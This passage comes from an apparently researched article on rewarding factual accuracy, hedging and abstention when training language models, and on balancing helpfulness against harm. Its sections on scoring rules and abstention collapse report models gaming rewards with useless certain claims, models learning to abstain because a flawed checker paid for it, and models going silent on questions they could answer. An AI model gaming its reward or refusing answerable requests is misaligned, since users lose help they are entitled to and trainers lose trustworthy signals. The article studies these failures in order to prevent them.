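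Most of this advantage seems to come from revising claims one at a time. Goren and colleagues found that selective abstraction was only 7% better on biographies and 8% better on LongFact than having the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without an ordered series of versions. For one model, it was very slightly worse on biographies. Revising the whole answer at once worked less well. With the same amount of information, the share of unsupported claims was 11 points higher on biographies and about 4 points higher on LongFact.

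The program that checked the claims against Wikipedia used gpt-oss-120b, one of the five models under test. On 500 claims that people had labelled, 92% of the claims it accepted were correct, and it accepted 91% of the correct ones. People and language models generally preferred the revised answers to the originals, though how much depended on the model. The method cannot fix a false claim that the model is confident about, because that claim never falls below the threshold.

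### Removing claims until a guarantee holds

Deleting doubtful claims is cruder, but it can come with a statistical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold from labelled examples so that errors on new examples stay below a chosen rate. Their procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4 answers a set of calibration questions, splits the answers into claims and scores each claim. The best scoring method they tried counts how often the claim appears in five other answers to the same question.
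2. People label the claims.
3. For each answer, the program finds the lowest cut-off at which every remaining claim is true and stays true if the cut-off rises.
4. The program sorts these cut-offs and picks one high enough to clear the required share of answers of all errors.
5. When GPT-4 answers a new question, the program deletes every claim below this cut-off, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a text.

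With 50 calibration answers and a permitted error rate of 20%, the program uses the 41st lowest cut-off. The cut-off that a new answer needs is equally likely to fall in any of 51 places among the other 50, so the chance that the 41st is high enough is at least 41/51, or just over 80%.

The guarantee covers the whole answer. At an error rate of 20%, at least 80% of answers should contain no false claims, which is much stricter than 80% precision. An answer with twenty true claims and one false one counts as a failure. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a weaker version that tolerates a set share of false claims in each answer, but found it gained little.

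Researchers labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. About a quarter of the original biographies were free of false claims, and removing around half of the claims raised this to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by around 15 percentage points, from about 75%. For mathematics solutions, removing about a tenth of the steps produced a similar improvement.

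Filtering removed the date of birth and award nominations from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy but kept his newspaper career, books and teaching. It removed every claim from a biography of the Colombian athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the reply became a suggestion to use a search engine. That reply satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims. How much text remains depends on how well the confidence scores separate true claims from false ones.

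The guarantee also holds only on average over questions like those in the calibration set. If most of those questions concern presidents and a few concern obscure botanists, the overall error rate can be 20% while biographies of botanists are wrong far more often. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the guarantee can fail when the mix of questions changes. With a small calibration set, the error rate can also depend on which questions happen to be in it. When they repeatedly split their data at random, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

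Training the model further would change its answers, so a designer would have to recalibrate afterwards. The guarantee also depends on how the claims are labelled. Mohri and Hashimoto did their own labelling and counted subjective claims as acceptable, so praise for a singer's "soulful voice" would pass. If an automatic checker supplied the labels, the guarantee would cover only the errors that the checker can detect.

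*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes this method as scoring claims independently, since each claim only has to follow from the truth by itself. Nothing ensures that the remaining claims fit together. This matters most in mathematics, where deleting a wrong step can leave later steps without support.

Goren and colleagues adapt the idea to vaguer claims. For each claim in a calibration set, their program finds the lowest confidence threshold at which the selected version is true, then uses these values to set one threshold for new answers. They set a target for the share of false claims, so one error doesn't make the whole answer a failure. Across 500 trials on each dataset, with 30% of the questions used for calibration, the average share of false claims was close to the target, with some variation between trials.

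### Points for a hedged claim

A model can also keep a precise claim but hedge it, as in "Claes was probably born in 1871". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed how to train this behaviour in a 2023 talk reported by the technology news site The Decoder. He thought a model can learn how to express uncertainty by imitating examples, but needs reinforcement learning to learn when to express it. He also saw a problem with reward models trained on rankings, because they give no good signal of how much better one answer is than another.

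Suppose a plain claim earns 1 point if true, loses 4 if false, and scores 0 if omitted. The next table shows how the model's best choice changes under four different payoffs for a hedged claim.

| Hedged and true | Hedged and false | Omit the claim | Hedge it | State it plainly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | below 67% | 67–86% | above 86% |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | below 17% | 17–89% | above 89% |
| 0.5 | 0 | never | up to 89% | above 89% |
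| 0.2 | −2 | below 80% | never | above 80% |

The first, second and fourth rows rank the five outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: a plain true claim, a hedged true claim, no claim, a hedged false claim and a plain false claim. Yet the model should hedge at confidence levels between 67% and 86% in the first row and between 17% and 89% in the second, and it should never hedge in the fourth. The ranking alone therefore doesn't determine when the model should hedge.

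The third row shows the loophole that critics of hedging worry about. If a false claim carries no penalty when preceded by "probably", the model gains by adding every guess that has some chance of being true. A biography could list ten possible birthplaces and earn half a point for the right one. Penalizing hedged errors removes this incentive. In general, hedging is worthwhile for some claims without creating this loophole if the penalty for a hedged error is greater than zero but less than λ times the reward for a hedged true claim.

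Even with good payoffs, a single kind of hedge covers a wide range of probabilities, and a reader who sees "probably" can hardly tell whether the model is 67% or 86% sure. The model could instead state a probability, which the designer then has to score. A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster maximizes its expected score by stating the probability it actually holds, and strictly proper if no other probability does as well.

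The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule. Its penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If a model has 70% confidence in Claes's birth year, its expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50%, and 0.30 for stating 100%. Hedging every claim at 50% adds a large penalty when confidence is high. At 98% confidence, the expected penalty is 0.02 for stating 98% and 0.25 for stating 50%.

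A strictly proper rule also penalises hedging every claim equally when some are more likely to be true than others. Suppose a biography has ten claims that are each 95% likely to be true and ten that are each 45% likely. A model that attaches "70% sure" to all twenty is calibrated, because on average 70% of them will be true, but the reader can't tell which claims are more likely to be true. Under the Brier score, its average penalty is 0.21 per claim, compared with about 0.15 for stating the separate probabilities.

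This answers the objection for a fixed list of claims, but in a long answer the model also chooses the list. If each claim can only lose points, as under the Brier score, the best answer contains no claims. Adding 0.25 points per claim removes this penalty, because a claim given a 50% probability then scores exactly 0. The rule still rewards honest probabilities, but the model now gains by adding any claim whose probability is far from 50%, whether or not the claim is useful. "There is a 2% chance that Claes was born in Peru" has an expected score of 0.23, while an honest 70% on her birth year has an expected score of 0.04.

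### Scoring the reader's forecast

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* by taking the question from outside the answer. In their method, the model writes a paragraph, a reader uses it to answer a question the model hasn't seen in that form, and the reward depends on the reader's forecast. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts.

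In the first of two training stages, Llama 2 7B writes many paragraphs in response to the same request. A stronger model then summarises them in one paragraph and adds confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band and 5% another, the summary gives both names, with more confidence in the first. Llama then learns to imitate these summaries.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. Band and colleagues use a language model to turn a trivia question with a known answer into an open request for a paragraph on the topic. Llama writes the paragraph, then a smaller reader model lists the possible answers it finds there and assigns each a probability. The reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, which is another strictly proper scoring rule. A KL penalty keeps Llama from exploiting the reader model's mistakes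 too heavily.

Suppose the hidden question is where Claes was born, and the model is 90% sure of Ghent and 10% sure of Bruges. If its paragraph leads the reader to those probabilities, the expected reward is −0.33. Equal probabilities for the two cities would give −0.69, and 99% for Ghent would give −0.47, because of the heavy loss if the answer is Bruges. If the paragraph doesn't mention a birthplace, the reader model has no answer to extract and the reward is much lower still. The score discourages overconfidence, blanket hedging and leaving out what the reader needs, and it gives no credit for mentioning Peru.

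Band and colleagues compared this model with one they trained on the same trivia questions with a reward that depended only on whether the paragraph gave the correct answer. Readers of the linguistically calibrated model made much better calibrated forecasts, and their answers were at least as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers on the trivia questions, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the tests don't show how people would combine the stated probabilities with their own knowledge.

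The model also wrote better calibrated and more accurate biographies of 500 people, although it had never trained on biographies. Band and colleagues attribute at least some of the accuracy gain to a larger share of less precise claims, so scoring the forecast did not prevent vagueness. One reason may be that training tests each paragraph with only one hidden question, so the reward also reinforces sentences unrelated to it.

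In their example about the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model trained on correct answers alone stated without any doubt that Byrne was British, was born in 1949 and joined the Williams team in 1981. The linguistically calibrated model expressed 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African, so both birthplaces it gave were wrong. The only claim it described as certain was that he had a profound impact on the development of Formula 1 cars.

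## How training with an abstention option goes wrong

Under the net claim score, a rational model makes only the claims whose probability of being true is above Chow's threshold, λ/(1 + λ). But training adjusts the model a little at a time instead of applying this rule directly, and these adjustments can add up to a model that abstains on questions it could have answered correctly. Nearly all the evidence comes from short questions with one correct answer, where an answer amounts to a single claim.

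### A three-way reward that worked

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For a single claim, this is the net claim score at λ = 1. The paper compares this with a two-way reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Suppose GRPO samples two replies about the botanist Maria Claes, an abstention and an invented birth year. The two-way reward gives both −1, so the pair provides no training signal. Under the three-way reward, the abstention scores above the pair's average and the invention scores below it.

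They trained two small open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B when it could read retrieved documents.

| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| Two-way | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| Three-way | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

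In the paper's headline result, the three-way reward cut wrong answers by 28.9 points and raised the last column by 21.1 compared with the two-way reward. That column measures the same quantity that the three-way reward trains the model to maximize, so some advantage there was likely. But correct answers fell by only 7.8 points, which makes the change a net gain at any λ above about 0.27. On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-way reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

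In one variant, Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged the answers with a program that checked for an exact match with the reference text. The model trained this way abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. The program rejected many correct answers because their wording differed from the reference. At λ = 1, if a checker rejects more than half of all correct answers, even an answer the model is certain of has a lower expected reward than abstaining, so the model may have learned to abstain because the checker rewarded it.

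### How reward can rise while a model goes silent

A model can also stop answering when the checker makes no mistakes. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate. The model answers with probability g and otherwise abstains. If its answer would be right with probability p, the expected score is

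g × (p − λ(1 − p))

Training doesn't change g directly. It changes an underlying number, the log-odds of answering, and a small change in the log-odds changes g by g(1 − g) times as much. The reward therefore pushes on the gate with a force of

g(1 − g) × (p − λ(1 − p))

The factor g(1 − g) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. The reward signal fades because a model that almost never answers gets almost no feedback on whether its answers would be right.

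Trainers might expect the KL penalty to prevent this, since it is supposed to keep the model close to where it started. But its pull on the gate is

β × g(1 − g) × (distance from the starting log-odds)

The usual KL penalty also weights each difference by how often the current model produces the reply, so a reply it has stopped giving hardly counts. If the starting model answers with a probability of 88%, a model that never answers diverges from it by only about 2.1, which at β = 0.001 is a penalty of about 0.002 points. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, weighted by the starting model's replies, would make the penalty for never answering infinite, but standard training doesn't do this.

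Suppose half the training questions are about presidents, which the model answers correctly 95% of the time, and half are about obscure botanists, which it answers correctly 10% of the time. At λ = 4, answering a question about a president earns 0.75 points on average, and answering one about a botanist loses 3.5. A model that answers only the questions about presidents would average 0.375 points per question. Early in training, however, the model's tendency to answer is shared across both topics, so the large losses on botanists also make it less likely to answer questions about presidents.

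| Share of all questions answered | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 100% | −1.375 |
| 50% | −0.688 |
| 10% | −0.138 |
| 1% | −0.014 |

A trainer who watched only the reward would see it rise steadily, even though the model had stopped answering questions it could get right 95% of the time. Che and colleagues prove that in their setting the average loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

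Three conditions have to hold together for this collapse:

- Answering every question loses points on average. In the example, the model would be right 52.5% of the time, well below the 80% that λ = 4 requires.
- The questions share the machinery that decides whether to answer, and the confidence signal it uses has a limited range. If each question had its own separate gate, each gate would settle close to Chow's rule.
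- Abstaining is an action the model takes during training, so an abstention reveals nothing about the answer it replaced.

A model that has stopped answering can start again. It slowly learns to tell which questions are worth answering, and at some point answering them raises its reward again. But if its confidence signal is limited, this can take longer than any realistic training run.

### Tests on language models

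To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. The model had to begin each reply with one of two symbols, for answering or abstaining, so the researchers could read off its exact probability of answering.

The researchers tracked 500 separate questions that the model could answer well. In all three runs, the median probability of answering them fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, and was at most 0.002% by step 8,000. Yet when the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it still got 94% to 97% of them right. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left the rest of the training unchanged. The median then stayed at 100%, so the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model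 to stop answering the easy ones.

By the end of one collapsed run, the reward and the KL penalty had practically no effect on the model. On the same batch of questions, the strength of the reward signal was 108 in the control and 0 in the collapsed model.

In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version partly recovered from its collapse. Before training, this model already abstained on about half of the questions it could answer, so it was less overconfident than the smaller one. It still collapsed by step 10, and for roughly 6,000 steps it answered about once in 10,000 attempts. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the median probability of answering rose to 100%, but the average reached only 65%. One run cannot show whether larger models usually recover, or how long they take.

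The theorem also applies only to models that use separate parameters for deciding whether to answer and for producing the answer. It doesn't cover ordinary Transformers, the design behind most current language models, which use the same parameters for both. The tested models were ordinary Transformers and still collapsed, but only in a setup that forced them to choose between answering and abstaining at the first symbol. Che and colleagues didn't test abstentions written in the model's own words, and they built the training mixtures to meet the first condition.

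That condition may be common. AA-Omniscience, a public test of factual knowledge, uses the same three-way score as TruthRL, and only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when it launched in 2025. On questions that hard, most of the models would probably lose points by answering everything. Newer models may do better, and a trainer can choose easier questions.

TruthRL's success is only partly consistent with this account. Che and colleagues suggest that retrieved documents can make answering everything profitable, which removes the first condition. This fits the results with retrieval, where the Llama model trained with the two-way reward answered nearly everything and got 60.3% of CRAG questions right. Without retrieval it got only 42.8% right, so answering everything lost points. The model trained with the three-way reward still answered 55% of the questions without retrieval,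 and got 38.7% of all the questions right. If the training questions were equally hard, the first condition held, yet the model didn't collapse. It abstained in ordinary text, and its decision may have depended on more information than the theorem's gate allows.

### Why a penalty of 4.5 can act like a penalty of 1

GRPO adds a separate problem when it divides the difference between each reply's score and the group average by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the reply. Suppose seven of the eight replies in a group abstain and score 0. The table shows how the division affects the one reply that answers.

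| The one answer | Reward | Group average | Distance from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| Wrong, λ = 1 | −1 | −0.125 | −0.875 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, λ = 4.5 | −4.5 | −0.563 | −3.938 | −2.65 |

A larger penalty increases the distance from the mean and the standard deviation by the same proportion, so dividing one by the other cancels the penalty's size. The advantage is therefore always √7 for a correct answer and −√7 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, its average advantage is (2p − 1) × √7, which is positive when p is above 50%, but with a penalty of λ = 4.5 the model should answer only when p is above 82%.

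At λ = 4.5, a claim that is 70% likely to be true has an expected score of 0.7 − 4.5 × 0.3, or −0.65, but when only one reply in a group is an answer, GRPO makes the model more likely to state the claim. When several replies are answers, the size of the penalty matters again and training discourages the claim. The two effects can balance when the model answers about once per group. For questions the model has a 50% to 82% chance of answering correctly, the group size then determines how often it answers, which the designer did not intend.

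Che and colleagues confirmed this with a small gate trained on measurements from a fixed language model. They found that penalties of 1, 4 and 9 had the same effect when answers were rare. Trainers can keep the intended penalty by subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, as RLOO does. But this alone doesn't prevent the collapse, since the 1.5B runs used RLOO and still collapsed.

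Some trainers discard groups with identical rewards and sample new ones, but for the same total number of samples, the reward moves the model just as far towards silence. If a model answers once in 1,000 attempts, about 99% of groups of eight contain only abstentions. Replacing those groups gives each training step a stronger effect, but each step also needs proportionally more samples.

### When a small change in the reward silences a model

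Designers can also vary only the reward for abstaining. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, using MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. If abstaining earns r points, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The table shows the results for two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B.

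| Abstention reward | Answer above | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0% |

Neither Granite nor Qwen abstained when the reward for abstaining was −0.5. This was reasonable, because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time and so scores the same on average. Raising the reward from −0.25 to 0 increased Granite's abstentions from 7% to 78%, and at 0.3 it never answered. Qwen changed much more gradually.

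The first of the three conditions for collapse fits this difference well. Without an abstention option, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right, which is above the thresholds for the two lowest rewards and below those for the two highest. Qwen got 67.5% right, which is above all four. But the results don't show that training caused a mistake, because a model that can't tell which of its answers are right should abstain on everything once its average accuracy falls below the threshold. Granite could tell to some extent, since 15 of the 21 answers it gave at a reward of 0 were right. The percentages are also imprecise, since there were roughly 100 test questions.

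Training can also fail when the model rarely abstains to begin with, because GRPO can't reinforce a reply that the model never gives. On a set of open mathematics problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, and not at all after training with a reward of −0.25. Jha and colleagues then taught Granite to imitate answers in which they had replaced a random 30% of the solutions with "I don't know". After subsequent reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, it abstained on 39% of the problems.

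### Rewards that depend on the question

Several teams have tried to prevent excessive abstention by adjusting the reward to what the model knows about each question. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that early in training, many groups of responses contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. In such a group, any abstention reward above the score for a wrong answer makes abstaining more likely. They call the result an "abstention trap". When they trained Qwen2.5 7B with TruthRL's three-way reward on questions people typed into Google, it abstained on 83% of them.

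KARL's reward depends on whether any reply in the group is correct. If at least one is correct, correct answers earn 1 point, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none are correct, abstentions earn 1 point and wrong answers earn −1. In the first of two training stages, some questions use a simpler reward that rewards only correct answers, so groups containing only errors and abstentions give no training signal. In the second stage, every question uses the KARL reward.

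This reward also lowers the threshold for answering. Suppose k replies in a group are answers, each right with probability p, and the rest are abstentions. If we ignore the division by the standard deviation, training makes answering more likely on average when p is greater than (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k answers are wrong. The threshold falls from 50% with one answer to about 20% with seven, because one lucky guess is enough to penalise an abstention.

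The results for Llama 3.1 8B show the same tendency. The last column gives the highest λ at which the KARL model has a better net score than the one with the three-way reward.

| Test | Three-way reward: correct / wrong | KARL: correct / wrong | KARL better below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google questions | 34.9 / 11.5% | 42.7 / 16.7% | λ = 1.5 |
| General trivia | 61.4 / 6.3% | 67.9 / 8.6% | λ = 2.8 |
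| Biomedical questions | 39.0 / 4.0% | 57.7 / 9.5% | λ = 3.4 |
| School science, multiple choice | 71.9 / 10.0% | 80.0 / 10.9% | λ = 9.0 |

KARL gave more correct answers on all four tests, but also more wrong ones. At λ = 4, it would be the better choice only for the school science questions. Gao and colleagues used a reliability score from earlier work, and KARL had the best score on all four tests.

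TIAR, by Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), instead estimates p as the share of correct answers among a group's attempts and derives an abstention reward of 1 − 2p. Abstaining on a question that the model gets right 20% of the time earns 0.6 points, and abstaining on one that it gets right 70% of the time costs 0.4. Pan and colleagues criticise the three-way reward for using a fixed threshold of 50% whatever the difficulty of the question. But their reward has the same threshold. An attempt is worth 2p − 1 on average, and abstaining is better when

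1 − 2p > 2p − 1

which again means p below 50%. Only the strength of the signal changes. At p = 20%, abstaining beats answering by 0.6 points under the three-way reward and by 1.2 points under the new one. At p = 70%, answering wins by 0.4 and 0.8.

Pan and colleagues don't put this reward directly into GRPO, because a higher reward for abstaining also raises the group's average reward. In a group with one correct answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions, this would reduce the correct answer's advantage from 1.89 to 1.26. Correct answers to hard questions are already rare. TIAR therefore calculates the advantages with the ordinary three-way reward, then adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention. In their tests, putting the reward directly into GRPO lowered accuracy by 0.76 points compared with the three-way reward.

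The measured benefit of TIAR is small. It detected questions that call for abstention better than the three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets. All the results come from single training runs. Abstention and accuracy were both good when Pan and colleagues multiplied the correction by 0, 0.5 or 1, but much worse when they multiplied it by 0.3. A real effect would probably be smoother, so chance may explain some of these differences.

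*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan et al., 2026) presents AWA-RL, a method for training models that search Wikipedia before they answer. Correct answers earn 1 point and wrong ones earn 0. A general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B model trained with an additional reward of 0.05 points for each abstention abstained 99.9% of the time. With these rewards, answering earns more on average than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above 5%, and the same model reached 49.3% accuracy when trained without an abstention reward. The model may have rarely found correct answers before it learned to search, and then stopped attempting them. If so, whether answering everything earns less than abstaining depends on what the model can do at the start of training, rather than what it could eventually learn.

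Teaching the model to search first, by imitation, prevented the collapse. Even with 0.8 points for abstaining, this version abstained on only 44% of questions. AWA-RL replaces the fixed reward with

1 − p^γ

where p is the model's success rate on that question, measured before this stage of training. The "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the model abstains more often than expected and raises it when it abstains less.

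Unlike TIAR's correction, γ changes the threshold. Ignoring the further adjustment, a model should answer when p is above 1 − p^γ, or above 50% at γ = 1 and about 25% at γ = 0.2. After the imitation stage, the model with γ = 0.2 answered 52.9% of questions correctly and was right in 66.2% of its attempts. Without an abstention reward, these figures were 55.2% and 55.9%. AWA-RL also did slightly better than a fixed reward at similar abstention rates. With γ = 0.25, the model abstained on 22.5% of questions and got 50.9% right, compared with 23.9% and 48.8% for a fixed reward of 0.2.

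### Training confidence and abstaining later

A different approach is to remove abstention from training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model answer every question and state its confidence, c, as a number. With "correct" equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

correct − (c − correct)²

The second term is the Brier score, so a model does best by stating its actual probability p. Its expected reward is then p². If the model is 70% sure that Claes was born in Ghent and 10% sure of Bruges, and it states those probabilities, its expected reward is 0.49 for answering Ghent and 0.01 for answering Bruges.

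The first term is necessary. With the Brier score alone, honest reports on Ghent and Bruges would earn −0.21 and −0.09, while "Claes was born on the Moon, 0% sure" would earn a perfect 0. Even with the first term, replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score would bring the problem back. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, which is still less than the Moon answer's 0. Band and colleagues could use a logarithmic score safely because their model didn't choose the hidden question.

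Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several passages, some of which they had removed. With a reward for correctness alone, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With the combined reward, the gap was 3 points, and accuracy was almost unchanged (62.1% against 63.0%). On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap fell from 46 to 21 points, which is still too large for an 80% confidence threshold to reliably select answers that are right at least 80% of the time.

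Che and colleagues recommend this kind of training as the remedy for collapse. The model cannot abstain during training, so it answers every time and always receives a signal about whether it was right. After training, a program withholds answers whose confidence is below ρ*, so a designer can change the error penalty without retraining the model.

They also recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. Damani and colleagues weight the two equally, which makes the expected reward p², where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is almost flat near zero, so improving from 0% to 1% on a very hard question adds only 0.0001 to the expected reward. With a weight of 2 on correctness, the same improvement adds 0.0101.

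On the trivia mixture that had made the 1.5B model stop answering, this training raised the share of easy questions the model would answer, once the threshold was applied, from 47% to about 80%. In the one run with the 7B model, the share reached 98%. The confidence values came from a small added component that read the model's internal state, so these experiments don't show that confidence stated in words would work as well. The experiments also used a program to grade answers against known solutions. A language model grader that gives credit for vague or hedged answers would weaken the incentive to report honestly.

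### What carries over to long answers

Declining to write a biography at all is close to the all-or-nothing choice in these experiments, and GRPO's arithmetic applies to it directly. If seven of eight replies about Maria Claes abstain and one is a biography, the biography's advantage is 2.65 if its net claim score is positive and −2.65 if it is negative, so a score of 1 counts as much as 12, and −3 as much as −20. If a biography has a 60% chance of scoring 2 and a 40% chance of scoring −10, its expected score is −2.8, but training on such groups makes the model more likely to write it.

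It is less certain whether training would make a model that writes long answers abstain from every request. The original Llama 2 7B had a negative average score on biographies at λ = 1, so answering every request lost points overall, yet the version trained with ReSearch and RLOO still wrote about half of them. It may have avoided collapse because its training used drafts prepared in advance, so it kept receiving scores for written biographies no matter how often it would have abstained itself. None of the studies of collapse has tested the more usual procedure, in which the model writes new long answers throughout training.

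In a long answer, a model can also reduce its losses without declining the whole request, for example by leaving out Claes's birth year but keeping her profession. It can still leave out too much, as the shrinking answers under grounding-only rewards showed. KnowRL's released model resembles the collapse more closely, since it declined 93% of short questions when Amatya and colleagues tested it, but they didn't measure whether its reward signal had vanished.

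Confidence reports are harder to apply to long answers. A single probability can't show which of a biography's twenty claims are doubtful, so the model would have to report a probability for each claim, and a program could then delete the claims below ρ*. But the reward used by Damani and colleagues depends on someone else choosing the question. In a long answer, the model would choose which claims to make, and it could again raise its score by making claims that are certain but useless. A trainer would still need a checklist or a set of hidden questions to determine which claims deserve credit.

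## Adding a term for harmful content

Accurate instructions for making a bomb would earn a high net claim score, and training on that score would remove errors that might have kept the bomb from working. An accuracy term can therefore reward a sentence for being true while a harmlessness term penalises it for being usable for harm.

Accuracy and harmlessness can also conflict inside the model. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that training for factual accuracy often weakens a model's refusals. It traces this to internal components that carry information about both invented facts and refusal, so changing one disturbs the other. It proposes identifying the features involved in refusal and protecting them while the model trains on other data.

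### An answer with safe and risky parts

A long answer can be acceptable in one paragraph and risky in the next. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) uses 200 questions from real patients. One patient asked whether they could stop taking Prozac at once if the side effects became too much, or would have to wean themselves off it. The study marks instructions and a schedule for reducing the dose as the risky parts of a possible answer.

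Suppose a general reply about stopping an antidepressant makes four true claims: that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, that doctors usually reduce the dose gradually, that the prescriber can plan the reduction, and that severe side effects need prompt attention. A fuller reply adds three true claims that set out a typical week-by-week dose schedule. The schedule could match a textbook and still harm a patient whose current dose, illness or other medicines make it unsuitable. Suppose the developer's safety policy therefore forbids giving the schedule.

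| Reply | True claims | Net claim score | Allowed by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 4 | 4 | yes |
| General advice and schedule | 7 | 7 | no |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 0 | yes |

The net claim score ranks the reply with the schedule first. A yes-or-no safety label rules out that reply but is the same for the general advice and the bare refusal. A designer needs both kinds of information to rank the general advice first.

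### Two sets of preferences in one reward model

The oldest of the common designs trains a single reward model on two sets of human comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. To measure how far the two sets conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data. A model trained on only one kind did significantly worse than chance on the other. For example, if a user asks for help robbing a bank, a reward model trained only on helpfulness data presumably gives a higher score to the reply with the better plan.

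Mixing the data largely solved this for large models. Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model learns to identify the kind of request and apply the matching standard, and that larger models do this better. When they raised the weight on harmlessness comparisons from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% for their largest (52 billion).

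The first language models trained on these rewards were still too cautious, which Bai and colleagues blame on how they collected the data. On harmful requests, workers picked the worse of two replies, so the model learned what to avoid but not what an excellent reply looks like. They wanted a model that would explain why a request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary helpfulness requests, and planned to have workers choose the best reply in future.

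### Harm as a limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) uses a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm. Crowdworkers first label each answer as safe or unsafe, where safe means that it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a prompt about how to become a serial killer, for example, a well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The workers agreed with each other more often on these separate judgements (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%).

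The cost model learns from both the rankings and the labels, so its scores have a meaningful zero. Harmful answers should score above zero and harmless ones below. Training then maximises average helpfulness while keeping average cost, plus a safety margin, at or below zero. In practice the algorithm maximises

helpfulness − m × (cost + margin)

and adjusts the multiplier m as it goes. If the model's answers exceed the limit on average, m rises and harm becomes more expensive. If they stay within it, m falls and helpfulness counts for more. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, changes the logarithm of m by a step size times m times the average excess. With m = 1 and a step size of 0.1, an average excess of 0.5 raises m to about 1.05, and an average of 0.5 below the limit lowers it to about 0.95.

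Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca 7B. After the first round, they added new prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. They also compared one round of their method with seven fixed weights on the harm term, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

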